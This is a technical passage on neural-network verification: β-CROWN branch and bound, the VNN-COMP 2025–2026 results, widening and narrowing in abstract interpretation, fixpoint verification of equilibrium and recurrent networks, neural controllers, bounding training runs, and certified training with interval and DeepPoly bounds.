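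The verifier can now minimise the right side over the whole square, which gives −|2 − β| − |β − 1|. The bound is −3 as before when β = 0, −2 when β = 0.5, and −1, the exact value, when β = 1.

β-CROWN introduces a multiplier for each split neuron when back-substitution reaches that neuron's layer. It then adjusts the β's and the slopes α together by gradient steps. As with the α's, the search can stop at any time, because every non-negative β gives a sound bound. If the intervals for the hidden neurons stay fixed, the best α's and β's give the same bound as the linear program with triangles and sign constraints. β-CROWN can also adjust these intervals during the search, which can make its bound tighter than that of the linear program.

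A graphics processor can process many cases at once in this way. Wang and colleagues tested their method on 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per property. On the network called Base, a verifier that used BaBSR and linear programming took 2,368 seconds on average, examined about 1,000 cases, and ran out of time on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN with filtered smart branching took 118 seconds, examined about 208,000 cases, and ran out of time on 3%. It examined far more cases but spent about 4,000 times less time on each. With BaBSR instead of filtered smart branching, β-CROWN took 226 seconds, almost twice as long.

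Splitting also did better than constraining several neurons jointly. On a small convolutional MNIST network, DeepPoly proved 15.8% of the images robust and PRIMA proved 59.8%. β-CROWN with splitting proved 72.7%, in about 7 seconds per image compared with PRIMA's 42. Attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 73.2%.

Joint constraints can still reduce the number of splits needed. For the network above, adding the joint constraint u + v ≤ 2 to the relaxation proves the property without a case split. Such an inequality is called a *cutting plane* because it cuts away part of the relaxation without excluding any real behaviour. Like a sign constraint, it can be added to bound propagation with a multiplier.

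The verifier α,β-CROWN combines β-CROWN with two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. BICCOS infers its cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself. NeuralSAT, another verifier, borrows a related technique from logic solvers. If it has proved the property for every input that makes one neuron active and another inactive, it can skip all later cases with that combination. In 2025, α,β-CROWN added Clip-and-Verify, which removes the parts of a case that are already proved. Its developers measured a reduction of more than half in running time on one group of control problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

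### Complete, but exponential in the worst case

Once a case fixes the sign of every unstable neuron, the network is an affine function on that case and linear constraints describe the inputs in it, so the bound is exact. With n unstable neurons there are at most 2^n such cases, which means the search always ends with a proof or a counterexample.

Some combinations of signs are impossible, and a complete verifier has to detect them. CROWN can do this only with the β's, which let the bound grow without limit when a constraint is impossible. For example, no point of the square satisfies x1 + x2 − 3 ≥ 0. The term −β(x1 + x2 − 3) is at least β everywhere on the square, so increasing β can raise the lower bound above any number, which proves that the case is empty.

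Guy Katz and colleagues proved in their 2017 paper on Reluplex that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because anyone who guesses the right signs for all neurons can check the guess with one linear program. It is NP-hard because a network can encode a logical formula. Take a formula in which each clause, such as "p or q or not r", needs at least one true part. Give every logical variable an input x between 0 and 1, with 1 for true, and build two outputs:

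- For each clause, a neuron computes max(1 − s, 0), where s adds x for each plain variable and 1 − x for each negated one. With inputs of 0 and 1, this is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons.
- For each variable, two neurons compute x − max(2x − 1, 0), which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum over all variables.

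The formula can be made true exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A fast method for verifying all ReLU networks would therefore solve this logic problem quickly, whereas every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

Particular instances can be much easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that includes 100 networks encoding random formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them, with an average time limit of 100 seconds per network, although 100 variables have 2^100 possible combinations of values.

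### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

A verifier can also split the input ranges into smaller boxes. For the two-neuron network above, three boxes are enough to prove y ≤ 2.5: one with x1 ≤ 0, and two with x1 ≥ 0 that differ in the sign of x2. However, no finite number of boxes gives the exact maximum of 2, because the ReLU for b switches along the diagonal x1 = x2, and some box always contains the end of this diagonal at (1, 1) together with points on both sides. A split on the sign of b divides the inputs exactly along the diagonal.

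Input splitting works well when there are few inputs. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with five inputs and 300 neurons each. Cutting every input range into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes, and each cut narrows the ranges of many neurons. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so even halving every range would give 2^3072 boxes, and halving only one changes the neurons' ranges very little. Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split neurons. PyRAT, an abstract interpreter based on zonotopes, splits inputs on small networks and ReLUs on large ones, while CORA splits both.

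When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, some properties took days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Agate, an early version of a tool that splits only the inputs and bounds each resulting box with intervals, proved 85 of the 139 true properties. It proved none of the 25 properties that the best tools proved on a set of fully connected image classifiers, and none for some larger networks with only four or five inputs. Having few inputs is therefore not enough if the bounds are too loose.

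### The verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on cloud computers that cost the same, with a time limit for each problem. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. In 2025, α,β-CROWN won ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT on 16 regular and 9 additional benchmarks.

In 2026, 13 tools took part, and the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 problems (94%). Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108 (92%). PyRAT and NeuralSAT came next, with 79% and 78%. None of the developers' descriptions of their tools mentions merging neurons.

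Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples with PGD and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. The table compares its results with the winner's.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Average time limit | Problems | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 100% | 49.5% |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 | 100% | 76.2% |
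| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 80% | 16.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 88.5% | 17.5% |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 61.5% | 0% |
| VGG16 | 150,528 | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 100% | 0% |

Over the whole regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, not many fewer than the winner's 1,182. But it produced only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. The more elaborate methods therefore help mainly with proofs. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of these methods on the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks, because the benchmarks' designers had removed problems that CROWN alone could prove.

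The overall share of 94% also depends on the mix of problems. Almost a third are about the sentence classifiers, which have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the others. The largest network, VGG16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny, with only two or three layers, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their problems unsolved. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but it gave wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the transformer benchmark has hardly any known counterexamples that could expose an error. For traffic-sign classifiers with weights of 1 and −1, the tools found counterexamples but no proofs.

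A verifier can run out of time even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems for six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. It left 5% undecided overall, and 14% for a wide CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255. The 2026 competition included 60 problems from this collection, many of them chosen because they were slow or undecided, and α,β-CROWN solved 38.

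## Loops, widening and networks that iterate

Branch and bound on a feed-forward ReLU network always finishes eventually, but an analyser that follows a program loop one iteration at a time may never stop, because the loop can run any number of times.

### Kleene iteration, widening and narrowing

Take the program

```
x := 0
while x < 100 do x := x + 1
```

where x is an integer, and look for an interval X that contains every value x can have when the test comes up. X has to contain 0 and, for each of its values below 100, the next value as well. One pass of the analysis therefore computes

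F(X) = [0, 0] ⊔ ((X ∩ (−∞, 99]) + 1),

where ⊔ is the join. *Kleene iteration* starts from the empty set and applies F until nothing changes. It produces [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on, and reaches [0, 100] after 101 passes. Without the test x < 100, it would never stop.

*Widening*, written ∇, extrapolates instead. If a bound has moved outwards since the last pass, the usual widening for intervals replaces it with infinity, so [0, 0] ∇ [0, 1] = [0, ∞). The next pass gives F([0, ∞)) = [0, 100], which lies inside [0, ∞), so the analyser can stop. Any interval X with F(X) ⊑ X is sound, because it contains the starting value and no pass through the loop leads out of it.

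The last pass also produced a better interval than the one it started from. *Narrowing*, written Δ, keeps such improvements. The usual narrowing for intervals replaces only infinite bounds, so [0, ∞) Δ [0, 100] = [0, 100], and another pass changes nothing. The loop ends only when x is at least 100, and the interval limits x to at most 100, so x = 100 after the loop. The Cousots' first analysis in 1975 had no narrowing, so it found only j ≥ 11 for a loop that ends with j = 11. Cousot recalls that they tried recurrence equations and other methods before thinking of replacing unstable bounds with infinity. They invented narrowing after noticing that extra passes improved a finished result.

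Cousot and Cousot (1992), in *Comparing the Galois Connection and Widening/Narrowing Approaches to Abstract Interpretation*, require two things of a widening:

- x ∇ y encloses both x and y.
- For every increasing sequence x0 ⊑ x1 ⊑ x2 ..., the sequence y0 = x0, y1 = y0 ∇ x1, y2 = y1 ∇ x2, ... stops growing after finitely many steps.

The interval widening meets the second condition because each bound can jump to infinity only once. A narrowing must return an element between y and x whenever y ⊑ x, and must stabilise after finitely many steps. The result is sound because it stays above y. An operator that extrapolated downwards, as widening does upwards, could exclude values that occur.

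Monniaux (2009) found in *A minimalistic look at widening operators* that a correctness proof does not need many of the usual conditions, such as the requirement that the sequence keep growing. The final check F(X) ⊑ X is enough, however the analyser arrived at X. *Decoupling the ascending and descending phases in Abstract Interpretation* (2022) reports that several domains have no proper narrowing operator, because an analyser can instead stop the descending passes after a fixed number.

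Kleene iteration stops by itself on a domain with finitely many elements, so such a domain needs no widening, which loses precision. For any single program, a finite domain with just three elements does as well as an infinite one with widening. The elements are "no value", "any value" and the final result A, so building the domain requires knowing A. Cousot and Cousot consider all loops that count from some n1 to some n2. Interval analysis with widening and narrowing finds [n1, n2] for each of them, so a single domain that matches it on all these loops needs infinitely many elements.

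An analyst cannot always pick the necessary elements by reading the program either. One of Cousot and Cousot's examples is a function that returns X − 10 if X > 100, and otherwise applies itself four times, starting from X + 33. The analysis finds that the second branch returns a value between 91 and 93, although neither number appears in the program.

A careless widening can still do worse than a coarse finite domain. Suppose x starts at 1 and each pass either adds 1 or resets x to 0. After one pass the interval is [0, 2]. Both bounds have moved, so the widening returns all the integers, whereas the domain of signs proves x ≥ 0. The widening would return [0, ∞) if it let a moving bound stop at 0 before going to infinity.

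### Networks whose output is a fixpoint

Feed-forward networks need none of this, but an *equilibrium network* contains an unbounded loop. It applies the same layer f to the input x and an internal state s until the state stops changing, then computes the class scores from that state. The final state is a fixpoint, s* = f(x, s*), but in general an input may have no fixpoint or several. In 2020, Ezra Winston and Zico Kolter introduced *monDEQs*, equilibrium networks whose weights are constrained so that every input has exactly one fixpoint.

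*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) presented Craft, a verifier for monDEQs, a type of equilibrium network. Craft encloses only the network's final states, because only those matter in an equilibrium network. In an ordinary program, every pass through a loop matters because any of them might divide by zero.

A loop with one variable shows the difference. Let x be fixed somewhere in [0.9, 1], and repeat

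```
s := s/2 + x
```

The fixpoint is s = 2x, so the set of fixpoints is [1.8, 2]. Kleene iteration from s = 0 joins the states of all passes, which produces [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 1.5], [0, 1.75] and so on, tending to [0, 2]. Most of this interval consists of states that the loop only passes through before converging.

Leaving out the joins would be unsound. The passes from s = 0 would then give [0.9, 1], [1.35, 1.5] and [1.575, 1.75], and none of these intervals contains a fixpoint.

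Craft instead looks for a set that the loop maps into itself. One pass takes [1, 3] to [1.4, 2.5], which lies inside [1, 3]. A real run that starts anywhere in [1, 3] is therefore in [1.4, 2.5] after one pass and stays there. The run converges to 2x, so 2x must lie in [1.4, 2.5]. Further passes give [1.6, 2.25], [1.7, 2.125] and [1.75, 2.0625], halving the distance to [1.8, 2] each time. The interval [1, 3] need not contain the usual starting state, 0, because the fixpoint does not depend on where the run starts.

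### The two theorems behind Craft

Let g be one pass of the loop and g# a sound transformer for it over all the inputs considered.

The *fixpoint contraction* theorem assumes that the real iteration converges to a unique fixpoint for every bounded input, and that the abstract elements represent closed sets, which include their own boundary. Let S_n enclose the states after n passes, and let S_(n+1) = g#(S_n). If S_(n+1) ⊑ S_n, then S_(n+1) contains the fixpoint of every input. The proof is the same as for [1, 3]. The states after n + 1 passes lie in S_(n+1) and hence in S_n, so by soundness the next states also lie in S_(n+1), as do all later ones. Because the set is closed, it also contains their limit, the fixpoint.

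The *fixpoint set preservation* theorem assumes the same convergence, and also that g is locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any point it magnifies small differences by at most a bounded factor. Under these assumptions, every sound transformer maps an element that contains all the fixpoints to another that contains them all. This holds because g maps each fixpoint to itself, so the transformer's output must include it. The Lipschitz condition ensures that g leaves the limit of the iteration unchanged. If g moved the limit, it would also move all nearby states away, and the iteration could not converge.

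The second theorem is needed because abstract transformers for networks are often not monotone, so an element computed after the contraction may not be contained in the previous one. The later element is still sound and usually much tighter.

Applying the layer directly can diverge even when a fixpoint exists, so practical solvers mix the old state with the new one:

s := max((1 − α)s + α(Ws + Ux + b), 0).

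This converges only if α is small enough, but Müller and colleagues prove that the step preserves fixpoints for every α from 0 to 1. At a fixpoint, any positive component of Ws + Ux + b equals the corresponding component of s, so mixing the two changes nothing. If the component is not positive, s is 0 there and the ReLU returns 0 again. Craft therefore first finds a contraction with a different solver, which converges for any positive step size. It then usually switches to the formula above and chooses whatever α gives the tightest bounds.

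### A domain with a fast inclusion test

Craft must repeatedly check whether one shape lies inside another. This is easy for boxes, but boxes are too imprecise. Zonotopes gain new noise symbols with every pass, and deciding whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete. An approximate test exists, but its running time grows roughly as p^6 for a state with p components.

Müller and colleagues designed the *CH-Zonotope* for this purpose. It is the sum of a box and a zonotope whose error vectors (the coefficients of the noise symbols) form a basis of the p-dimensional space. To test whether it contains another shape, Craft writes the other shape's error vectors in this basis and adds up the absolute values of the resulting coefficients.

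Suppose the outer shape has error vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the inner one has (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). Both have the same centre and no box part. In the outer basis, the inner vectors have coefficients (0.25, 0.25), (0.25, −0.25) and (0.5, 0). Their absolute values add up to 1 for the first basis vector and 0.5 for the second. Neither sum exceeds 1, so the inner shape lies inside the outer one. If the inner shape has a larger box or a different centre, Craft treats the part the outer box does not cover as extra error vectors.

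The test takes time proportional to about p³. For p = 100, this is about a million steps, compared with a trillion for p⁶. The test is sound but can miss an inclusion. To keep the number of error vectors at p, Craft regularly replaces a longer list with p new vectors that define a set containing the original one.

Craft also deliberately enlarges the shapes, because small ones can fail to contract. In the one-variable example, starting from the fixpoint 1.9 gives [1.85, 1.95] and then [1.825, 1.975]. These intervals grow towards [1.8, 2] from the inside and never contract, whereas the larger [1, 3] contracts at once. On an MNIST network with 87 state variables, Craft found a contraction for all of the first 100 test images and proved 30 robust. Without the enlargement, it found a contraction for only 50 and proved 9 robust. With boxes alone, it proved none. It also proved none when it could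 use only elements that lay inside their predecessors, so its proofs here depended on fixpoint set preservation.

The most precise earlier method, by Tong Chen and colleagues, uses semidefinite programming and could handle at most 87 state variables. The table compares the two methods on the same 100 images and gives the average time per correctly classified image.

| State variables | Change per pixel | Robust against attacks | Proved by Chen and colleagues | Proved by Craft |
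|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.01 | 98 | 98 (402 s) | 98 (1.0 s) |
| 40 | 0.05 | 70 | 18 (196 s) | 36 (17 s) |
| 87 | 0.01 | 99 | 98 (1,388 s) | 99 (1.4 s) |
| 87 | 0.05 | 75 | 24 (600 s) | 30 (16 s) |

At the larger radius, Craft still left about half or more of the possibly robust images undecided. It did better on convolutional networks. For a CIFAR-10 network with 800 state variables, it proved 29 of 100 images robust at radius 2/255, and attacks left only 32 correctly classified. These proofs apply to the exact fixpoint, which a real solver only approximates.

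The method also works on ordinary numerical programs. For a loop that computes square roots of numbers in [16, 25], Craft encloses the results in [3.887, 5.104], while Kleene iteration gives [0, ∞). The program stops slightly before the exact fixpoint, and allowing for this widens Craft's interval only to [3.885, 5.106].

For these loops, contraction takes the place of the joins and widening used in program analysis. This requires a convergence guarantee, which monDEQs have by design and most program loops lack. Even with that guarantee, the enclosures may fail to contract although the real iteration does. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (2026) extends certified computation to networks whose own update does not contract, as long as the update of some established solver does. The procedure stops within a polynomial number of steps, with or without a result.

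### Recurrent networks and the wrapping effect

A recurrent network also applies one layer repeatedly, but to a new input at each step. For an input of known length, a verifier can write out all the steps as one deep network. Errors in the bounds then accumulate from step to step. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, fed CIFAR-10 images to recurrent networks in pieces. For each of 50 images, they increased the perturbation radius until linear bounds no longer proved robustness, then tried to recover the proof by splitting a few unstable neurons. On a network with 64 ReLU neurons, this worked for 32 of the images when each was fed in 8 pieces, but for only 12 images when each was fed in 32 pieces.

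For inputs of unlimited length, the bounds have to stay finite however many steps follow. Whether they do depends on how well the domain suits the network's update. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* gives the following example with two state variables and an input x in [−ε, ε]:

```
new h1 := 0.6*(h1 + h2) + 0.5*x
new h2 := 0.6*(h2 - h1) + 0.5*x
```

Apart from the input, each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a factor of 0.85, so the state never gets further than about 4.7ε from the origin. But the smallest box around a square rotated by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square, so the box grows by a factor of 0.85·√2 ≈ 1.2 at each step. After 50 steps its radius is about 23,000ε. This is the *wrapping effect*, which Ramon Moore described in the 1960s. Discs avoid it here because a rotated disc is still a disc. Astrée used ellipses to solve the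 same problem for digital filters, whose state also rotates as it shrinks.

Some recent architectures never rotate their state. In Mamba, an alternative to the transformer with a state of fixed size, each state variable follows h := a·h + u, where a lies between 0 and 1, and both a and u depend on the input but not on h. This update has the same form as the loop s := s/2 + x, so interval analysis loses no precision over time once the analyser has intervals for a and u. For a = 0.5 and u in [0.9, 1], the formula for the limiting interval gives [1.8, 2].

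For architectures that do rotate the state, the tightness of the bounds depends heavily on the choice of domain. On two trained networks of this type, boxes overestimated the effect of a tiny perturbation by a factor of about 10^65, even with no text before the document. Discs overestimated it by a factor of between 5,200 and 6,200, however long the preceding text was.

LSTMs and GRUs, two older recurrent architectures, are harder to analyse because their updates also depend on the state through *gates*, which control how much of it to keep. The trained networks usually contracted, but their interval versions expanded. With boxes, the analyst proved nothing when perturbing a single word 128 or more steps before the end. Zonotopes with more noise symbols allowed proofs for words further back, but it is an open question whether any domain of fixed size can handle these networks over an unlimited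 number of steps.

Xie and Alanwar also trained small classifiers to keep their certificates over unlimited contexts. The classifiers read a fixed text, repeated any number of times, and then a film review, and an attacker can replace words with synonyms. A network with Mamba-like updates classified 83.7% of the unaltered reviews correctly, and for 72.2% of the reviews the certificate covered every number of repetitions. The trade-off was a short memory, with no detectable trace of a review left in the network's state after 4,096 words of other text. The guarantee is also limited to the repeated text, as the method proved nothing when the context could be any sequence of words from a set of eight.

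Training on short texts can hide how wide the intervals become on longer ones. Suppose a state variable follows h := a·h + (1 − a)·v with v in [−1, 1] and a = 0.9999. After 512 words its interval has a radius of only 0.05, but the radius tends to 1 as the text grows. This variable barely affects a training loss computed on 512 words, so training can lower the loss by making variables change more slowly instead of making them more robust. Computing the loss from the limiting interval prevents this.

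### Neural controllers in a feedback loop

A neural controller reads the state of a physical system, such as the position and speed of a drone, and chooses an action. The action changes the state, and the controller reads the new state. Even if an analyser has tight bounds on the controller and the system separately, combining them can give loose bounds. Suppose the controller computes u = −0.5x and the system moves to x + u, so the state halves at every step. If x lies in [−1, 1], then u lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and adding the two intervals gives [−1.5, 1.5]. The interval grows by half at every step because interval addition ignores the relation between the state and the action.

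*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) keeps this relation. It alternates between CROWN's linear bounds for the controller and *Taylor models* for the motion. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. Both parts of the loop use this representation. The result covers a finite period.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) distinguishes *concrete* analysis, which encloses the states after each step before computing the next, from *symbolic* analysis, which treats several steps as one problem. Symbolic analysis preserves relations between the steps, but the problem grows with every step it includes.

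Proving safety over unlimited time requires an invariant, which is a set that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and that every step maps into itself. In the example, [−1, 1] is an invariant because a step takes it to [−0.5, 0.5]. Unlike Craft's sets, an invariant has to contain the starting states, because the system could crash before it reaches the equilibrium.

Engineers often describe such a set with a *barrier function* B, which is at most 0 at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. No step may lead from B ≤ 0 to B > 0. For the example, B(x) = x² − 1 works if the unsafe states are those with |x| > 1. B can come from any source, including another neural network. The verifier then has to check only a single step, which contains no loop if the controller is feed-forward. This turns a proof for unlimited time into an ordinary verification problem, although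 finding a suitable B can be hard.

*Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) combines barrier functions with intervals. The method sets up two coupled copies of the system's equations, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper bounds. A single trajectory of this doubled system gives a box that contains all possible states at every time t ≥ 0, although the box is useful only while it stays small.

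Training can help with that. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues propagate whole sets of inputs through the controller during training and penalise large output sets. Verifiers could then handle input perturbations up to nine times as large as with standard reinforcement learning.

### Bounding a training run

Training is itself a loop. Each step computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. If an attacker may have altered some of the examples, the final parameters are uncertain. *Abstract gradient training* puts an interval around every parameter and carries these intervals through each update. The number of steps is known in advance, so widening is unnecessary.

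Each update must account for both the altered examples and the uncertainty that earlier steps left in the parameters. If the training program clips every component of each example's gradient to [−κ, κ], replacing n of the b examples in a batch changes each component of the average gradient by at most 2κn/b, with the parameters held fixed. If the network classifies a test image the same way for every parameter setting in the final box, no allowed alteration of the training data could have changed that classification.

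A model with one parameter shows what can go wrong. It learns the average m of ten numbers between 0 and 1 by repeating

```
w := w - 0.5*(w - m)
```

Suppose nine of the numbers add up to 5 and the attacker chooses the tenth, so m lies in [0.5, 0.6]. If the analyser simplifies the update to w/2 + m/2, the interval for w tends to [0.5, 0.6] from any starting point. If it evaluates the update as written, it treats the two occurrences of w as independent, and each update turns an interval of width d into one of width 1.5d + 0.05. The width grows without limit, although the real training run converges.

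A neural network's gradient depends on products of many parameters, and no simplification of this kind removes all the repeated variables. Training usually has no convergence guarantee to exploit either. The intervals therefore tend to widen with every update, so short runs with few altered examples are much easier to bound than the training of a large model.

### Generating text token by token

A language model also runs in a loop when it writes text. It computes a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), adds one token to the text, and takes the extended text as its next input. Verifiers for transformers handle inputs of a given length, and the certificates for Mamba-like networks concern the label a network assigns to a text. Neither covers the loop in which a model's output becomes its input.

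If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, a verifier could in principle proceed one token at a time. If it proves that every prompt in a set leads to the same first token, it can append that token and analyse the second step. Verifying 100 tokens this way takes 100 proofs, each on a longer text. When the bounds leave two tokens possible, the verifier has to follow both continuations, and if this happened at every step, there would be 2^100 continuations after 100 tokens.

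Joining the continuations avoids this growth but loses a lot of precision. The model represents each token as a vector, and a box around the vectors of two unrelated tokens contains many points that correspond to no token. The Mamba-like certificates failed for sets of only eight words, which suggests that such boxes quickly become useless.

Most chatbots also pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so without a cut-off for unlikely tokens, every text is possible for every prompt. A worst-case bound on the output then has to include every text, whatever the model, so a useful guarantee would have to limit the probability of an unwanted text instead.

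## Training a network so that it is easy to bound

Universal approximation theorems guarantee that some network has nearly exact interval bounds, but they give no practical way to find it. *Certified training* searches for such a network by gradient descent. It keeps the domain fixed, usually to intervals, rather than refining it, and changes the weights until that domain is precise enough.

### From a box to a gradient

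Ordinary training computes the class scores for an image and combines them into a loss, usually the cross-entropy

ln(1 + Σ e^(y_j − y_L)),

where L is the correct class and the sum runs over the other classes j. The loss is close to 0 when y_L is far above every other score. The training program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In 2018, two groups led by Matthew Mirman and Sven Gowal replaced the scores with interval bounds. For each training image, the program now takes five steps:

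1. It encloses the allowed images in a box of radius ε around the training image.
2. It propagates the box through the layers by interval analysis.
3. For every wrong class j, it computes a lower bound m_j on y_L − y_j over the box.
4. It puts these worst-case differences into the loss, which becomes ln(1 + Σ e^(−m_j)). No image in the box has a higher loss than this.
5. It differentiates the result with respect to the weights. The bounds contain only sums, products, absolute values and maxima, so ordinary training software can compute the gradient.

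A network with two hidden neurons shows what this does to the weights. Let x range over [1, 3], and let d be the score of the correct class minus the score of the only other class:

```
h1 := max(x, 0)
h2 := max(x, 0)
d  := v*h1 + w*h2
```

With v = 2 and w = −1, d equals x, so its true minimum is 1. Interval analysis gives a lower bound of 2·1 − 1·3 = −1, and the proof fails.

While w is negative, the interval bound is v + 3w, because w·h2 is smallest when h2 is at its upper end. A gradient step on this bound therefore raises w three times as much as v. With a step size of 0.5, v rises to 2.37 and w to 0.10. Both weights are now positive, so their terms no longer cancel and the interval bound equals the true minimum, 2.46. Ordinary training at the centre, x = 2, raises both weights by the same amount, to 2.12 and −0.88, and leaves the interval bound at −0.52. Even training on the exact worst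 case, x = 1, would raise both weights equally.

The cancellation served no purpose in this example, but a real network may rely on the difference between two neurons to separate one class from another. The interval loss still penalises that difference.

Bounds for the full radius are too loose to train a newly initialised network. Gowal and colleagues therefore had to increase the radius gradually over hundreds of passes through the training data, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) recount in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Later initialisation and regularisation methods shortened this phase.

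### Why tighter bounds train worse networks

The same procedure works with other bounds. DeepPoly's bounds are much tighter than interval bounds on an ordinarily trained network, so they should train better networks. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* with five kinds of bounds, using each for both training and verification. To measure tightness, they took an ordinarily trained MNIST network, plotted the share of images each method certified against the radius, and computed the area under the curve.

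| Bounds used | Area under the curve | Loss continuous | Sensitivity | Certified, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | low | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | low | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN with interval bounds for hidden neurons | 2.15 | no | high | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | high | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| DeepPoly | 3.36 | no | high | 70.2% | out of memory |

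Intervals are the loosest of the five methods, but they certified the most images on all but one of the networks tested. On that one, a fully connected network for pictures of clothing, the third method certified 41.1% and intervals certified 40.4%.

hBox is exact on affine layers and uses an interval only for the output of each unstable ReLU, so it is never looser than interval analysis. On any given network, it certifies every image that intervals certify. With a perfect optimiser, training with hBox would therefore do at least as well as training with intervals. Since it does worse in practice, gradient descent must be finding worse weights.

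Jovanović and colleagues explain this by two properties of the loss, one of which is discontinuity. DeepPoly's area rule switches between two lower bounds for a ReLU, and the switch can make the loss jump. Take y = max(x + w, 0) + 1 with x in [−1, 1], which has a true minimum of 1 at both w = −0.01 and w = 0.01. DeepPoly computes a lower bound of 1 at w = −0.01, but at w = 0.01 the rule switches to the other line and the bound drops to 0.01. Just before the jump, the slope of the bound with respect to w is 0, so the gradient does not indicate the coming drop. Interval analysis returns 1 at both values of w.

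The other property, *sensitivity*, measures how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. If all the first-layer weights shift by δ times a fixed direction, interval bounds are piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ and DeepPoly use the slope u/(u − l), where both l and u depend on δ, and later layers combine many such fractions. For five affine layers of 100 neurons with ReLUs in between, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues gives an upper limit of 5.4 billion on the degree of the resulting polynomials, compared with 1 for intervals. Functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

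Comparing five methods that differ in several ways cannot show which property causes the damage, so Jovanović and colleagues also made interval bounds worse on purpose. In one version, they widened the input interval of every ReLU by 1.5 on each side. In another, the extra width varied between 0 and 1.5 in a sawtooth pattern as the ends of the interval moved, which made the bounds tighter than in the first version but discontinuous. With one jump per unit, the discontinuous version certified 79.6% of MNIST images, compared with 77.3% for the continuous one. With 1,000 jumps per unit, it certified 11.3%, about the accuracy of a network that always gives the same answer. Tighter bounds therefore help, but enough jumps can outweigh the benefit.

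Changes to the tight relaxations that removed a discontinuity often loosened the bounds or introduced another discontinuity, and none of the modified relaxations did better than intervals.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, kept the bounds but smoothed the loss by averaging it over random Gaussian changes to the weights. In the example above, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the averaged bound is 0.85 at w = −0.1, 0.54 at w = 0 and 0.27 at w = 0.1. The averaged loss has no jumps, so its gradient reflects the drop before w reaches it. Too large a standard deviation flattens the loss so much that its minimum disappears.

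Training has to estimate the average from samples. PGPE does this by evaluating the loss at 256 randomly changed copies of the weights and deriving an update direction from the differences. On a small MNIST network at radius 0.1, with ordinary gradients, interval training certified 91.2% of the images and DeepPoly training 90.0%. With PGPE, interval training certified 87.0% and DeepPoly training 91.5%. Because PGPE needs no gradient of the bounds, it could in principle also train with joint constraints on several neurons, a direction that Mao and colleagues recommend after proving the limits of such constraints.

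A second method, RGS, averages the gradients at only two changed copies and runs up to 40 times faster. Its estimate is inaccurate near a jump. At w = 0 in the example, the averaged bound has a slope of −3.5, but RGS averages the slopes on the two sides, 0 and 1, to give 0.5, which has the wrong sign. RGS still worked well in experiments. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a network with 1.25 million parameters reached a certified accuracy of 59.3% with DeepPoly and RGS, compared with 56.4% for one of the best interval-based methods.

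At larger radii, interval training with ordinary gradients still did better than DeepPoly with PGPE. DeepPoly is also too slow for training networks of about 17 million parameters, the size at which interval-based methods get their best results.

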